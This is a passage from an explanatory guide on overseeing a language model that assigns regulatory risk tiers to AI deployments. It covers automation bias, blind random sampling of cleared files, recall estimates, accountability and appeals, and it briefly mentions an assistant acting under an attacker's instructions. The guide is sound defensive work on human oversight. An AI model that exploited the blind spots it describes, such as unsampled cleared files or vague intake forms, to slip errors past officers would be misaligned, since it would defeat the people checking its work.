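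The study had no group that worked without suggestions, so the 31% may partly reflect how hard those cases were. Still, the result is worrying for risk tiering. A compliance officer will probably notice if the model copies the wrong number of users from a form, but may accept the mistake that changes the tier, which is the model's claim that ranking applicants is a "preparatory task".

Some participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the others, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false objections. Overall accuracy was about the same (68% with this requirement and 66% without it). A compliance form that requires an explanation only when the officer overrules the model could have a similar effect. It would be safer to ask for a short reason whether the officer accepts or overrules the model's answer.

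A bonus for the most accurate participants had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, but fewer than half of the participants answered the survey about their attitudes.

The model's explanations can also mislead people. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work in which misleading explanations made people perform worse even when the AI's suggestion was correct. Suppose the model's explanation is that Harrow Freight's CV tool "only organises applications, which is preparatory work". The officer may check whether organising counts as preparatory but not whether the tool does anything else.

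### Why people miss rare cases

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of them when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found a similar pattern in 2013. Radiologists missed 12% of cancers when half of the mammograms showed one, but 30% when the researchers mixed the same cases into routine screening, where cancer is rare.

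Both studies involved searching images, so they are only indirect evidence about reading compliance files. If the effect carries over, triage should help officers catch dangerous deployments among the flagged files. In the batch of 10,000 deployments, flagging raises the share of dangerous files from 2% to about 25%, so officers find one often enough to stay alert. But only 40 of the 9,350 cleared files are dangerous, about one in 234. An officer checking those could read for weeks without finding a dangerous file, and might then overlook one.

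### When to show the model's answer

An organisation can show reviewers the model's risk tier before they read a file, reveal it after they choose their own, or show them only the evidence.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and Chen compared the two orders with 70 clinicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Accuracy was 85% when clinicians saw the model's diagnosis first, 82% when they gave their own first, and 75% with conventional resources. In a trial of this size, the three-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance. The researchers didn't plant errors in the advice, so the trial provides little evidence about which order protects people better when the model is wrong.

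Asking for the officer's answer first also gives the organisation a record of what the officer thought before seeing the model's tier. It can then measure how often officers disagree with the model and how often they change their minds. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) used this order for labelling text, and the model still found some examples that the annotators had overlooked. In *From Tool to Teammate*, the model also wrote a comparison of its own diagnosis and the clinician's, with criticisms of each. But this order saves little time, because the officer has to read the file without help.

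The evidence for withholding the label altogether is less direct. Agarwal and colleagues found that contextual information improved radiologists' performance on average, while AI predictions didn't, but no model had selected that information. If a reviewing model quotes "recruiters make every decision" and leaves out the sentence on ranking, it can mislead an officer without suggesting a tier. The organisation could instead ask the model for the strongest passage in favour of each plausible tier and a list of the questions the file leaves open.

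Another option is to show the answer with a warning. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 doctors. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light based on ratings by three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit may be smaller in practice, because the light would be green for any error that all the models shared.

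Nobody seems to have compared these options on real compliance files. For deployments that could do serious harm, a cautious choice is to show officers the evidence and have them record a tier before revealing the model's. For routine files, the time saved may justify showing the model's tier first.

### Why flagged files can't reveal the misses

Suppose officers read all 650 flagged files in the batch and judge every one correctly. They find 160 dangerous deployments and 490 false alarms. If the model had missed 400 dangerous deployments instead of 40, its recall would be 29% instead of 80%, but the flagged files and the officers' findings would be the same.

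Feedback from officers can also make the problem worse. They will complain about the false alarms, and the organisation may raise the threshold without noticing that the model now misses more of the dangerous deployments.

### A blind random sample of cleared files

The sample should be random, because officers who choose files themselves will look where they already expect problems. It should also be blind, meaning that officers don't know whether the model flagged or cleared a file, because they may otherwise defer to the clearance.

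If 40 of 9,350 cleared files are dangerous, the chance that a random sample of n files contains none of them is approximately

(1 − 40/9,350)^n

| Cleared files read | Dangerous files expected | Chance of finding none | Hours at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 | 65% | 50 |
| 300 | 1.3 | 28% | 150 |
| 700 | 3.0 | 5% | 350 |
| 1,500 | 6.4 | 0.2% | 750 |

A sample of 300 cleared files has about a 28% chance of containing no dangerous ones. A clean sample wouldn't show that the model had missed nothing, because it is consistent with as many as 93 dangerous files among those cleared. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, officers need to read about 700 cleared files, which takes 350 hours. Reading all the flagged files as well brings the total to 675 hours, compared with 5,000 for the whole batch.

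These figures assume that officers recognise every dangerous file they read. If they miss 30%, as the radiologists did in routine screening, the chance of finding no dangerous files in a sample of 300 rises to about 41%, and they need to read about 1,000 files instead of 700.

Mixing the sample of cleared files with the flagged files hides the model's decisions from officers and makes dangerous files less rare among those they review. If officers receive 700 cleared and 650 flagged files in random order, about 163 of the 1,350 are dangerous, or 12%. The organisation can also add files it already knows are dangerous, with identifying details changed. If officers recognise 14 of 20 such files, they are probably missing a substantial share of the other dangerous files too.

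The sample also gives a rough estimate of recall. If officers find three dangerous files among the 700 sampled, the best estimate is that about 40 of the cleared files are dangerous, but the true number could plausibly be between 8 and 117. Since the model caught 160 dangerous files, its recall could be between 58% and 95%. Pooling samples over several months would narrow this range, as long as the model, the threshold and the mix of files stayed the same.

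Finding even one dangerous file is useful because officers can work out why the model cleared it. If the form described a ranking tool as software that "organises applications", they can search the other cleared files for similar wording.

### Reading more files where the stakes are high

A simple random sample spends most of the officers' time on tools that could do little harm. An organisation can read a larger share of the files in areas such as hiring, credit and health. Suppose 850 of the 9,350 cleared files are in these areas and that they include 24 of the 40 dangerous ones. Officers could divide their 700 files like this:

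| Group | Cleared | Dangerous | Read | Dangerous files expected | Files each one read represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit and health | 850 | 24 | 500 | 14.1 | 1.7 |
| Everything else | 8,500 | 16 | 200 | 0.4 | 42.5 |

They would find about 14 dangerous files instead of three for the same amount of work. To estimate the total, they have to multiply the number found in each group by the figure in the last column. Dividing 14 by 700 would give a rate of 2% for dangerous files among those cleared, almost five times the true rate.

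The drawback is that officers learn little about the other 8,500 files. They will probably find none of the 16 dangerous ones, and finding just one would add 42.5 to the estimate. They still shouldn't skip this group, because a dangerous tool can end up in it if its form is vague. The organisation should also group files by facts that don't depend on the reviewing model, such as which department is buying the tool. If the model also does the grouping and misreads a hiring tool as office software, the tool will go into the group that officers check least.

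Reviewers can also use the model's scores to choose which files to sample. In the earlier example, 30 of the 40 missed deployments scored between 40 and 60, just below the threshold. Sampling more files from that range would find most of the misses faster, but some of the sample should still come from the lowest-scoring files, which include the other ten misses.

### Who answers for a wrong tier

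An officer who reads a file and approves its tier can explain the decision, but no officer decided on the cleared files that nobody read. The manager who approved the reviewing model, the threshold and the sample size should answer for those files. That manager should also sign a statement of how many dangerous deployments the organisation expects to miss. In the example, the statement would give an estimate of 40 and a range of 8 to 117.

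The person who fills in the intake form should be responsible for its accuracy, and the vendor for its own documentation. Officers should be responsible for what they approve, but only if they had the time and information to disagree with the model. If an officer has two minutes per file and sees the model's tier already filled in, the manager who designed the process deserves much of the blame for a mistake.

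Using a model doesn't transfer legal responsibility to it. Under the EU AI Act, the provider still has to justify an exemption from the high-risk category, even if a model suggested it. Because a team that wants to launch quickly benefits from a low risk tier, someone outside the team should be able to reopen the case.

### How to contest a tier

Suppose the model rates Harrow's CV tool high-risk and the recruitment manager disagrees. The manager should get the model's reasons along with the tier, so they can correct a mistake or supply missing evidence. A different officer should decide the appeal without seeing the original tier, and the stricter requirements should stay in place during the appeal.

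The officer should compare the new form with the old one. If the manager has only deleted the sentence about ranking, the tool may not have changed, so the officer needs to check it. The officer should also record whether the original mistake came from the form, the model or the organisation's reading of the law, so that someone can correct similar files.

Job applicants have more reason to contest a tier that is too low, but they may not know that Harrow uses the tool. A low tier can also take away their means of objecting. US agencies, for example, must offer an appeal to people affected by high-impact uses, so people may have no appeal if an agency wrongly rates a use lower. In the EU, anyone with grounds to believe that a system breaks the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, which can re-examine a provider's claim that its system isn't high-risk. Harrow could make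 complaints easier by telling applicants about the tool and naming a person to contact. But as in content moderation, complaints can't replace reviewing a random sample.

### When to review a deployment again

A correct tier can become wrong when the deployment changes. Harrow should reopen a file after any of these events:

| What changes | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Managers use the CV tool to choose drivers for redundancy | The tier, starting from a new intake form |
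| Underlying model | The vendor replaces the language model in the tool | The paired-CV and red-team tests |
| Permissions | The chat assistant can now edit applicants' files as well as read them | What the assistant could do by mistake or under an attacker's instructions |
| People affected | Harrow starts recruiting in Poland | Test results for Polish CVs and conversations |
| Law | An amendment adds a banned practice | Every approved use that the new rule might cover |
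| Harm | An applicant complains about an unfair rejection | The original file and similar deployments |

Software can detect some of these changes by comparing the live system's model version and access rights with those in the approved file. Meta uses AI to look for code that may no longer comply with its requirements. But these checks may miss a new purpose, because managers could start using the same ranked list to decide whom to dismiss without any change to the code or permissions. Harrow should therefore give each approval an expiry date and ask the people who use the tool what they do with it.

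Harrow should also recheck old files whenever the reviewing model, its prompt or its threshold changes. It can run the new version on everything that the previous one cleared and send officers any file that now gets a higher tier. The new version may repeat some of the old one's mistakes, so officers should also read a fresh random sample of the files that both versions cleared.
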